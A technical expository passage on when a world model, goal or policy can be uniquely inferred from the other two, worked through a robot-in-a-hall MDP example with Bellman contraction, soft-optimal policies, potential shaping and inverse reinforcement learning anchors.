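# Inferring a World Model, a Goal or a Policy from the Other Two: When the Answer Is Unique

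## World models, goals, policies and the meaning of identifiability

Control theory, economics and machine learning all describe a purposeful agent by a world model, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action; a goal, which ranks the outcomes; and a policy, the rule by which the agent picks what to do. The agent's behaviour comes from its world model and goal together. Anyone who has two of the three can try to work out the missing one. Sometimes only one answer fits, but often several do, and then even unlimited observation of the same kind will not settle which is right.

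The question goes back at least to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover its cost function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it from there through the economics of the 1970s to machine learning, where inferring a goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Much of the practical interest is in prediction. A purposeful agent changes its behaviour when circumstances change, so its past behaviour becomes a poor guide, but its goal may stay the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data contain little evidence about a lower tax. Economists therefore inferred consumers' preferences from their behaviour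 under the existing tax and computed how they would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions, though this forecast depends on the inferred preferences being accurate.

### Decisions in a Markov process

The shared framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in one of a finite set of states and takes one of a finite set of actions. The transition function P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that state s' comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects this probability. The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less.

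Suppose a robot moves between a hall H, a kitchen K and a charger C. In the hall it has two actions. Action a takes it to the kitchen with probability p and otherwise leaves it in the hall, perhaps because the door sticks. Action b always takes it to the charger. From the kitchen or the charger, either action returns it to the hall. Arriving at the kitchen gives a reward of x and arriving at the charger gives a reward of y, both positive. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The only free parameter in the world model is p, and the goal consists of x and y.

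Action a yields a reward only when it works, so its average reward is r(H,a) = px, while r(H,b) = y. Cao and colleagues point out that this averaging loses no generality within one fixed environment. It matters across environments, because repairing the door changes px but not x. A goal can also be a condition on the course of events, such as "reach the kitchen eventually". The agent then tries to make that condition as probable as it can.

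Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the phrase "world model" used for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and more. The theory of inferring one part of an agent from the others mostly needs the narrow sense, a transition function P. This may be the true function or the one the agent believes, and the two can differ. Economists often assume that they coincide, an assumption called rational expectations. It is a strong assumption, as Rawat and Rust say, but it lets an observer estimate P from recorded transitions and then treat it as given.

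A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a state, Vπ(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward under π. The Q-value Qπ(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation sets Qπ(s,a) equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

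Qπ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Vπ(s')

The sum runs over next states s', and Vπ(s) is the average of Qπ(s,a) over the actions the policy takes. A hard-optimal policy always takes an action with the highest value, so its value function satisfies V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a). Two actions can tie, so an MDP may have several optimal policies, but they all share the same values (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

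Some optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same state, so for the robot it is enough to compare "always a" with "always b". Under "always a", the robot collects x with probability p and is back in the hall two steps later; with probability 1 − p it is still in the hall after one step:

V(H) = p(x + γ²V(H)) + (1 − p)γV(H), which gives V(H) = px / ((1 − γ)(1 + γp)).

Under "always b" it collects y every second step:

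V(H) = y + γ²V(H), which gives V(H) = y / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ)).

Action a is optimal exactly when the value of "always a" is at least as large, that is, when

x/y ≥ (1 + γp) / (p(1 + γ)).

If the door never sticks (p = 1), the threshold is 1, and the robot goes where the reward is higher. At p = 0.5 the kitchen's reward must be at least 1.53 times the charger's, and at p = 0.1 at least 5.74 times. For a robot with γ = 0, which counts only the next step's reward, the threshold at p = 0.1 would be 10. A higher γ lowers the threshold because the robot loses one step in a failed attempt and can then try again.

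Hard-optimal behaviour gives an observer little to work with. The robot's choice stays the same over wide ranges of p, x and y and then flips. A soft-optimal policy takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ)

The sum runs over all available actions a'. The number λ, often called the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Near zero, the policy approaches the hard-optimal one, and for very large λ it approaches a uniform random choice. With p = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 1, the optimal Q-values in the hall are 6.90 for a and 6.59 for b. The robot takes a on 57.7% of its visits at λ = 1 and on 95.7% at λ = 0.1.

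Those figures use hard-optimal Q-values, as though the robot would choose perfectly from the next step on. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call the resulting policy Boltzmann-rational. They distinguish it from the maximum-causal-entropy policy, whose Q-values solve a Bellman equation with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) in place of the maximum. These softened values account for the agent's future randomness and include a bonus for it. For the robot at λ = 1, the difference is small, 56.7% against 57.7%.

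The randomness in the agent's actions can also be explained in two ways. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent always chooses the best action, but it looks random because the choice depends on small influences that the observer cannot see. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has a direct preference for mixing its actions. Under standard assumptions about the hidden influences, both explanations give the same softmax probabilities.

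### One relation with three unknowns

The policy, goal and world model are linked by one relation, that the policy π is optimal, in the hard or the soft sense, for the goal r in the world model P. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to organize three problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the paper's own result derives a world model from a policy and a goal. For a hard-optimal robot, the same inequality applies to all three problems.

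| Given | Unknown | Name of the problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 and x/y = 2 | Policy | Planning | Choose a, since 2 ≥ 1.53 |
| p = 0.5, robot always chooses a | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning | x/y is at least 1.53 |
| x/y = 2, robot always chooses a | World model | World-model recovery | p is at least 0.345 |

Planning returns an action, but inferring the goal or the world model returns a range, because many goals, or many doors, would have led to the same choice. Richens and colleagues learn much more from the policy than one bound on p. They consider an agent that takes its goal as an input, and they use its choices under many goals to recover the dynamics.

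Economists had already worked in that direction in particular cases. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning the game. The server's goal is almost certainly to win the game. Given this goal and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could recover the beliefs from the serves. These beliefs are the servers' own model of tennis, which may be incorrect.

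All three inferences require an assumption about how the agent gets from goal and world model to policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. Even in the robot's hall, it affects what we can infer about x/y. Suppose p = 0.5 and the robot always chooses b. Then x/y is at most 1.53 if the robot is hard-optimal with γ = 0.9, could be as high as 2 if it looks only one step ahead, and could be anything if it sometimes mistakes the worse action for the better.

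### What it means for an answer to be unique

The vocabulary for these ranges comes largely from econometrics. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of more than two dozen terms for identification, starts with what unlimited data of a given kind would reveal. For someone watching the robot, that is the exact probability that it chooses each action in each state. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data. A quantity is identifiable if observationally equivalent explanations always give it the same value. It is partially identifiable if the data rule out some of its values but leave more than one, and the remaining values form the identified set. In the table's last row, the identified set for p runs from 0.345 to 1.

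The problem remains when the robot is Boltzmann-rational. With λ = 1, p = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 1, the robot goes for the kitchen 57.7% of the time. A robot with a perfect door (p = 1) and a weaker preference for the kitchen (x = 1.31, y = 1) does so equally often. In the kitchen and at the charger, both robots choose each action with probability 0.5, since the two actions have the same effect there. The two explanations are therefore observationally equivalent, and no amount of watching would distinguish them.

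A quantity can be identifiable even when the explanation as a whole is not. Suppose a hard-optimal robot always chooses a, and the observer knows neither p nor x/y. The threshold is at least 1 for every p, so the observer can conclude that the reward x is at least as large as the reward y, but cannot tell how much larger it is or how well the door works. If the robot always chooses b, the observer cannot tell which reward is larger, because a bad enough door would explain that choice under any goal.

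Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the application. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates the ambiguity in a data source if every candidate that fits the data gives the same result in that application. The robots with p = 0.5 and p = 1 behave alike in their present halls, so either explanation is good enough for forecasting behavior there. But an observer who cannot tell the two apart cannot predict what the robot will do once someone makes sure that the door works. The robot's rate of choosing the kitchen will rise from 57.7% to 73.1% if the door was sticking before, and stay at 57.7% if it already worked perfectly.

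Identifiability is about what can be inferred from unlimited data, so it is separate from estimation error. Cao and colleagues first estimate the policy from how often each action is taken in each state, which converges to the true policy as the data grow. They then ask what the exact policy would imply about the reward. With a hundred visits to the hall, the estimate of 57.7% has a typical error of about five percentage points. A million visits would reduce that error to about 0.05 points, but still would not settle whether the door is bad or the preference is weaker.

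Whether an answer is unique is also separate from how much computation it takes to find. Rawat and Rust describe how a planning problem with d continuous variables becomes an MDP with Nᵈ states when each variable is put on a grid of N points. Six variables at a hundred points each make a trillion states, and a single pass of the simplest solution method takes work proportional to the square of that number. The optimal values are still unique, even if computing them this way is impractical.

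Mathematicians have an older and stricter standard, well-posedness, which Jacques Hadamard formulated in 1902. As *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) defines it, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists for all data, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. In *What can be estimated?* (2019), Maclaren and Nicholson equate identifiability with uniqueness alone and reserve "estimable" for problems that meet all three conditions.

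Existence fails for the robot if the observer knows that the kitchen gives half as much reward as the charger, yet sees a hard-optimal robot choose the kitchen every time. No value of p explains this behaviour, so the observer learns that one of the assumptions must be wrong. If every possible behaviour fits some goal, the observer can't detect a wrong assumption this way.

Stability is the easiest condition to overlook. Differentiation is the standard example. A function determines its derivative uniquely, but a ripple of height 0.001 that repeats a thousand times over the unit interval can throw the derivative off by more than 6. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) argues that even a unique and continuous solution can be useless in practice if small relative errors in the data become large errors in the answer. For example, take a nearly hard-optimal robot with λ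 = 0.05 and, as before, p = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 1. Its two Q-values in the hall differ by 0.31, and an observer who knows λ can recover this difference exactly from the ratio of the two choice probabilities. But the robot takes b only about once in 500 visits. An observer who sees b twice in 500 visits will estimate the difference at 0.28, and one who never sees it will get an infinite estimate.

### Counting free numbers

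A rough test for uniqueness compares how many numbers the data supply with how many are unknown. With three states and two actions, a stochastic policy has 3 free numbers, one for each state, because the two action probabilities in a state sum to one. A state-action reward has 6, one for each pair of state and action. A transition function has 12, two for each pair, because the three next-state probabilities for a pair sum to one. For n states and k actions, the counts are n(k − 1) for the policy, nk for the reward and nk(n − 1) for the transition function.

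With three states and two actions, a soft-optimal policy supplies 3 numbers. An observer who knows the transition function and wants the reward has 6 unknowns, 3 too many. Cao and colleagues show that in their setting exactly this ambiguity remains, one number per state, and that it corresponds to potential shaping. An observer who knows the reward and wants the transition function has 12 unknowns, and one who knows neither has 18. A hard-optimal policy supplies even less, since it only picks out one of eight possible assignments of actions to states. Rawat and Rust count differently, because they include the discount factor, leave out one reward per state and do not subtract the constraints that make probabilities sum to one. They get 22 unknowns against 3, which is still too many for the policy to determine.

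Having more unknowns than equations is the standard reason linear equations lack a unique solution, as *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) explains. The Bellman equation with a maximum or a softmax is not linear, and for such equations the count is usually only a hint. Here the count is enough to rule out uniqueness, because soft-optimal policies vary continuously with the reward and the transition probabilities. By a theorem of topology, any continuous map from an 18-dimensional region into a 3-dimensional one must send some different points to the same point. Some different combinations of goal and world model must therefore share a policy, as the robots with the bad and the perfect door do.

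Extra assumptions can reduce the number of unknowns. In the robot's case, the map of the building reduces 18 unknowns to three: p, x and y. The policy's three numbers still don't determine these unknowns, because the choices in the kitchen and at the charger are coin flips whatever p, x and y are. Only the choice in the hall carries any information about them.

Extra observations also help, by adding known numbers. If the same robot, with the same goal, works in a second building with the same three states and different but known transitions, its policy there supplies 3 more numbers and adds no unknowns. The two policies together supply 6 numbers for the 6 unknown rewards, but the reward is still not unique, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy in either building. Matching counts therefore don't guarantee a unique answer, since some of the numbers may be redundant.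 Observing the agent's Q-values as well as its choices gives 6 numbers for each goal instead of 3, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) uses such values to recover the world model.

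## From world model and goal to policy

Planning is the best-posed of the three problems. In a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, the optimal values exist, are unique and change continuously with the world model and the goal. The optimal policy may not be unique, and many combinations of world model and goal lead to the same optimal policy.

### Why the optimal values are unique

Start with any guess V at the value of each state. The Bellman operator T turns it into a new guess by looking one step ahead:

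(TV)(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

The optimal values are a guess that T leaves unchanged. If two guesses V and W differ by at most d in any state, then TV and TW differ by at most γd, where γ is the discount factor. Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. The bound holds because, for each action, the rewards are the same under both guesses, and the expected values of the next state differ by at most d, since an average of differences cannot exceed the largest one. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γd. Taking the best action cannot increase it, because the best values under V and W differ by no more than the largest difference for any single action.

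If T leaves both V and W unchanged, their distance satisfies d ≤ γd. Since γ < 1, d must be zero, so there is at most one solution. There is also at least one, because applying T repeatedly changes the guess by less and less until it converges. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem, which *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies to Q-values. For the robot with p = 0.5, x = 3 and y = 1, a first guess of zero gives values for the hall of 1.5, 2.18 and 3.09 in the first three rounds. After 50 rounds the guess is within about 0.05 of the true value, 10.34.

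In this argument, distance means the largest difference in any state. Rawat and Rust state the result for Euclidean distance, where it can fail. If only the guess for the hall rises by 1, the new guesses for the kitchen and the charger each rise by 0.9, so the Euclidean distance grows from 1 to at least 1.27.

Discounting is essential here. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* that for an agent that maximizes its average reward per step, the corresponding operator is not a contraction and may have several fixed points.

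### Where the policy stays open

When several actions share the highest Q-value, an optimal agent can take any of them or choose among them at random. In the robot's kitchen and at its charger, both actions lead back to the hall, so four deterministic policies are optimal even when only one action is optimal in the hall. Rawat and Rust say that one action is "generically" best, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the rewards will break a tie. But the rewards in real tasks often do produce ties. Xu argues that ties are common when developers train language models to reason, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer and earn the same reward.

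The world model and goal may also leave the policy undetermined in states that the agent never reaches, if "optimal" means best from the starting state rather than from every state. A robot that starts in the hall and always chooses a will never visit the charger. Suppose the charger had a third action with a reward of −100. A policy that would take this action there is still optimal from the hall, though not from the charger. As Skalse and colleagues note, an optimal agent may leave some reachable states unvisited, so even unlimited recordings of its behaviour would not show what it would do in them.

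Even more policies can be optimal when the goal is a condition on the course of events. Richens and colleagues define an optimal agent as one that maximizes the probability of meeting the condition from each possible starting state. If the goal is "reach the kitchen eventually" and p > 0, always choosing a succeeds with probability 1, but so does going to the charger a thousand times first. If the goal is "be in the kitchen at the next step", the robot must choose a once, and any behaviour after that is optimal.

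In the extreme case, the reward is the same constant c at every step. Every policy then has value c/(1 − γ), so all actions are optimal, as Cao and colleagues observe.

### How entropy regularization selects one policy

Entropy regularization removes ties by rewarding the agent for randomness. At each step the agent receives, besides its ordinary reward, λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). In a state with two actions, an agent that takes a with probability q then maximizes

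qQ(a) + (1 − q)Q(b) − λ[q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)].

Without the last term, this is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at one end, or everywhere if the two actions tie. The entropy term makes it a curve whose second derivative, −λ/(q(1 − q)), is always negative, so it has exactly one peak. At the peak, log(q/(1 − q)) = (Q(a) − Q(b))/λ, which is the softmax rule. The argument extends to any number of actions. The softened Bellman operator is also a contraction, so the Q-values in the formula are unique too. If the two actions tie, the agent takes each half the time, and if the reward is constant, it chooses uniformly in every state. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) uses this setting, in which each reward function has a single optimal policy.

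*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the optimal policy under entropy regularization might not be optimal for the original reward. With λ = 1, the robot heads for the kitchen on 70% of its visits to the hall and collects 8.53 in original reward instead of 10.34. With λ = 0.1, it heads for the kitchen on 99.99% of those visits and loses less than 0.001.

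### Errors in the world model

The robot's policy can be sensitive to small errors in its world model. With x = 3 and y = 1, its best action in the hall changes only at p ≈ 0.208:

| p | Value of always a | Value of always b | Hard-optimal choice | Soft-optimal rate of a (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.75 | 5.26 | b | 5% |
| 0.20 | 5.08 | 5.26 | b | 44% |
| 0.22 | 5.51 | 5.26 | a | 59% |
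| 0.50 | 10.34 | 5.26 | a | 99.99% |
| 1.00 | 15.79 | 5.26 | a | over 99.99% |

Suppose the door works 20% of the time but the robot believes it works 22% of the time. A hard-optimal robot will choose a on every visit when it should choose b. But it loses only 0.18, or 3.4% of the optimal value, because the two actions are almost equally good near the switching point.

Xu proves the corresponding result for errors in the goal. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy is continuous where the best action is unique, but it can jump at a tie, because an arbitrarily small error can make one of the tied actions worse than the others. Such an error cannot make a clearly inferior action optimal. A soft-optimal policy has no jumps, since the probability of any action changes by at most δ/(2λ(1 − γ)). This bound loosens as λ shrinks.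 An error in the transition probabilities affects the Bellman equation in the same way as an error in the reward, so a soft-optimal policy is also continuous in the world model.

A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how much value a wrong model can cost. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in any expected reward, and let ε_T be the largest error in any next-state distribution, adding up the absolute errors over all next states. Then the value of any fixed policy differs between the true and the wrong model by at most

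ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that an agent that plans in the wrong model loses at most twice this amount. The policy it picks looks at least as good in that model as the truly optimal one. Any loss must come from overrating the chosen policy, underrating the optimal one, or both, and the lemma limits each error. For the robot that believes 22%, ε_R is 0.06 and ε_T is 0.04, so the bound on its loss is 4.8. Its actual loss is 0.18.

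The second term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. From this, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that errors in the transition model are more serious than errors in the reward. Lobel and Parr find that the standard bound greatly exaggerates the danger at long horizons. Its proof lets the model misplace a further ε_T of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more probability than there is. They replace it with the smallest bound that always holds:

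1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

Their worst-case example is a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the wrong model includes a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. If this chance is 1% and γ is 0.99, the state's true value is 100, but its value under the wrong model is about 50. The standard bound would allow an error of 99. An agent with this model would prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.6 per step, which has a value of 60, and so lose 40. At γ = 0.9, the same model error only lowers the estimated value from 10 to 9.17. Planning is stable for any fixed γ < 1, but agents with γ close to 1 need much more accurate models.

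With infinitely many states, whether a small model error has only a small effect on the optimal cost can depend on how the error is measured. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, show under mild assumptions that the optimal cost is continuous when models converge in total variation, the distance that ε_T measures. This standard is demanding. If a machine moves deterministically and its model is always wrong by a millimetre, the total variation distance is as large as it can be. Their continuity results for weaker kinds of convergence, which treat a millimetre as a small error, require further conditions on the dynamics and on what the agent observes.

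### What planning needs besides a model and a goal

The robot's policy also depends on its discount factor, γ. With p = 0.25, x = 3 and y = 1, it should choose the charger if γ is below 0.5 and the kitchen if γ is above 0.5. Grand-Clément and Petrik use the fact that the difference in value between two policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many values, so the optimal choice can switch only finitely often as γ rises. Above some level, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, raising γ further doesn't change which policies are optimal. For this robot, that level is 0.5.

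If the agent has a fixed number of steps, the best action also depends on how many are left, as Zhu points out. The same robot with γ = 0.9 should try for the kitchen when it has two steps left, because it can still go to the charger if the door sticks. With one step left, it should go straight to the charger.

Planning also needs a description of what the agent can observe. Zhu notes that history matters when the state is hidden or the environment is unfamiliar. A robot that does not know p can learn about it by trying the door. After enough failures, it may do better to give up and use the charger, even though the hall and its goal have not changed. All this also assumes that the agent plans well, and real agents may not.

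Even with all these inputs, finding the unique optimal values can take a lot of computation. Repeatedly applying T cuts the error a thousandfold in 66 rounds at γ = 0.9, but takes 688 rounds at γ = 0.99. Policy iteration usually needs only a few rounds, but according to Rawat and Rust, the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. When the state variables are continuous, the number of grid states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. No general algorithm avoids this problem, and Rawat and Rust cite a worst-case lower bound from 1989 that grows as 1/((1 − γ)ε) to the power 2m + n, for m state variables, n action variables and a permitted error of ε. With six state variables and one action variable, halving ε multiplies this bound by 8,192. Problems with special structure can be much easier, and neural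 networks may provide good approximate solutions to some of them.

An approximate solution can also come close to satisfying the Bellman equation while its values are far from optimal. Adding a constant C to all the optimal values makes the two sides of the equation differ by only (1 − γ)C. At γ = 0.99, if every value is 10 too high, the two sides differ by just 0.1. Rawat and Rust point out that this particular error is harmless for planning, because a constant shift does not change which action is best.

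### What planning discards

With x/y = 3, always choosing a is optimal for every p above 0.208. The value of this policy rises from 5.26 at the threshold to 15.79 for a perfect door, but the robot's choice stays the same. The Q-values contain information about the door, but the agent discards most of it when it picks the action with the largest Q-value. Information about the goal is lost in the same way, since every ratio x/y above the threshold leads to the kitchen.

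This loss is unavoidable for hard-optimal agents. The robot has only eight deterministic policies, while the possible world models and goals form a continuum, so at least one policy must be optimal for infinitely many combinations of the two. A soft-optimal policy preserves more information, but different combinations can still produce the same policy, as with the sticking door and the perfect one.

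Skalse and colleagues group reward functions by the output they give, and call this grouping an invariance partition. They show that ambiguity about the reward function can only stay the same or grow with each further computation. Reward functions that give the same Q-values in an environment must also give the same optimal policies there, but the reverse need not hold. World models can be grouped in the same way, and different ones may share their Q-values, which is known as value equivalence.

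For the hard-optimal robot, each group is a region in a plane with p on one axis and x/y on the other. The threshold for x/y is the curve that separates the region where a is best from the region where b is best. In the two inverse problems, the range of goals that remain possible for a known door and the range of doors that remain possible for a known goal are each a slice through one of these regions.

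## From world model and policy to goal

In the simplest case of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the agent's transition function and discount factor, and has watched the agent in one environment for long enough to know its policy exactly. Without further restrictions, infinitely many rewards produce that policy. How much these rewards can differ depends on whether the agent is hard-optimal or soft-optimal.

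### The rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the rewards for which a given policy is hard-optimal. The simplest version uses rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. Under a policy π, the values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, where V and R are lists with one entry per state and P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, so the values are linear in the reward.

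The policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the policy's own action. In that case V satisfies the Bellman equation with a maximum, which has only one solution. Both Q-values in each comparison include R(s), which cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a short derivation. Only the expected value of the next state is left to compare:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

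Here P_a is the transition matrix for an agent that always takes action a, and the inequality must hold in every state. If two rewards satisfy these inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at zero. The zero reward is always a solution because it makes every policy optimal.

Take the robot with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 that always chooses a in the hall. In the kitchen and at the charger, both actions have the same effect, so the inequalities there are just 0 ≥ 0. Only the hall gives any information:

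0.655 R(K) + 0.345 R(H) ≥ R(C)

If the hall's reward is zero and the other two are positive, the kitchen's reward must be at least 1.526 times the charger's, the same threshold as before. Without these assumptions, very different goals also fit. The robot might be indifferent to the kitchen and dislike the charger. It might also like only the hall, since the sticking door keeps it there half the time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, similarly note that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

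An observer could require that a be strictly better than b. This excludes the zero reward, but it does not exclude any of the goals just described, or any reward that fits after it is scaled down to a millionth of its size.

If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, even more rewards fit the same policy. Any deterministic policy is optimal if the reward is 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for any other action. The policy may not be optimal if the positive reward for the observed action varies between states, though Cao and colleagues allow it to be any positive number in each state. For example, if that reward is 1 in the hall and kitchen but 100 at the charger, the robot should give up its 1 in the hall and take b to collect the 100.

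### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward leave optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the most important family of them. Choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and replace the reward r with

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s),

where the expectation is over the next state s'. The agent receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays the potential of each state it leaves.

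To see why behaviour stays the same, follow one course of events s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

After T steps, all the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T), and the second goes to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and lowers all the Q-values in a state s by Φ(s). The best actions remain the best, and soft-optimal choice probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state.

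Suppose that the robot's rewards are attached to its actions. In the hall, a earns 1.5 whether or not the door opens, b earns 1, and all other rewards are zero. Now give the charger a potential of 10 and the other two states a potential of zero. The reward for b becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the reward for leaving the charger becomes −10. The robot leaves the charger one step after choosing b, so the −10 is discounted to −9, which cancels the 9 that shaping added to b. From the hall, "always b" is still worth 5.26 and "always a" is still worth 10.34, so the robot still chooses a.

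Ng and colleagues also prove a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Unless one assumes more about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a bonus of this form or multiplying by a positive number may make the agent behave suboptimally. They trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not have this form. For example, if the robot received the bonus of 9 for going to the charger but did not lose 10 on leaving, it would go to the charger every time.

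The converse is about environments in general. In a single known environment, many reward changes other than potential shaping also leave a hard-optimal policy unchanged. For example, raising the reward for a from 1.5 to 5 is not potential shaping, but it doesn't change the policy because the robot was already choosing a.

### What soft-optimal choices reveal

For a soft-optimal agent, potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule, with the softened values from before, gives

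λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Subtracting the same equation for another action removes V(s), so the ratio of two choice probabilities determines the difference between the two actions' Q-values but not the Q-values themselves. For example, in a state with two actions, adding 100 to both Q-values leaves the policy unchanged.

The missing level is what separates present from future rewards. Substituting Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] and solving for the reward gives

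r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of states can take the place of V in this formula, and that each choice of v gives exactly one compatible reward. To check this, put the resulting reward into the softened Bellman equation with v as the guess. The right-hand side becomes

λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. The guess v is therefore a solution, and since the softened Bellman operator is a contraction, it is the only one. Under this reward the agent's value function really is v, and its soft-optimal policy is the observed π.

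One number per state is undetermined because v can be chosen freely, and changing v turns one compatible reward into another by potential shaping. Hard-optimal behaviour is less informative because it only rules out some of the rewards in the robot's six-dimensional space, and the set that remains is still six-dimensional.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest compatible reward, λ log π(a|s). Consider the earlier robot with λ = 1, p = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 1, whose maximum-causal-entropy policy takes a on 56.7% of its visits to the hall. The formula gives a reward of −0.57 for a, −0.84 for b, and −0.69 for either action in the other two states. This makes the reward for a 0.27 higher than for b, although the true reward averages 1 for both. The robot prefers a only because a failed attempt leaves it in the hall, able to try again, and the formula counts this future advantage as immediate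 reward.

As Rawat and Rust point out, this trivial estimate always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. It can still give wrong predictions. If someone repairs the door so that it always opens, the estimate implies that the robot will keep choosing action a 56.7% of the time, but the true rate will be 73.1%. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods implicitly make a similar assumption. These methods treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which models the agent as caring only about the present.

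### Restrictions that make the reward unique

An observer who knows something about the reward in advance may be able to rule out all but one value function. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to Hotz and Miller (1993) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others. If a₀ is the anchor in state s, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for the values:

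V(s) = r(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')].

This has the form of the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, with known rewards, so it has a unique solution. The values then determine all the other rewards, including their level. For the robot, let b be the anchor, with a reward of 1 in the hall and zero elsewhere. The equations give V(H) = 12.96, which yields the correct reward of 1 for a.

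Some problems have a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialized fiction. The study assumes that a reader who quits gets zero from then on, so the value of continuing from any chapter follows from how often readers quit there. If λ = 1 and 5% of readers quit at a chapter, its value is −log 0.05, or about 3.

Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If the observer assumes that b gives no reward in the hall when it really gives a reward of 1, the same equations yield a reward of 0.24 for a. The fit to the robot's behaviour is still perfect. But if the observer knows that a gives a reward only when the robot reaches the kitchen, this average of 0.24 implies x = 0.47, and the predicted rate of choosing a after a repair is 61.6% instead of 73.1%. An incorrect anchor selects the wrong member of the compatible family,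 and no amount of data from the same environment can reveal the mistake.

A different restriction is that rewards depend on the state alone. The immediate reward then cancels from any comparison between two actions, as it did for Ng and Russell, which leaves

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,b]).

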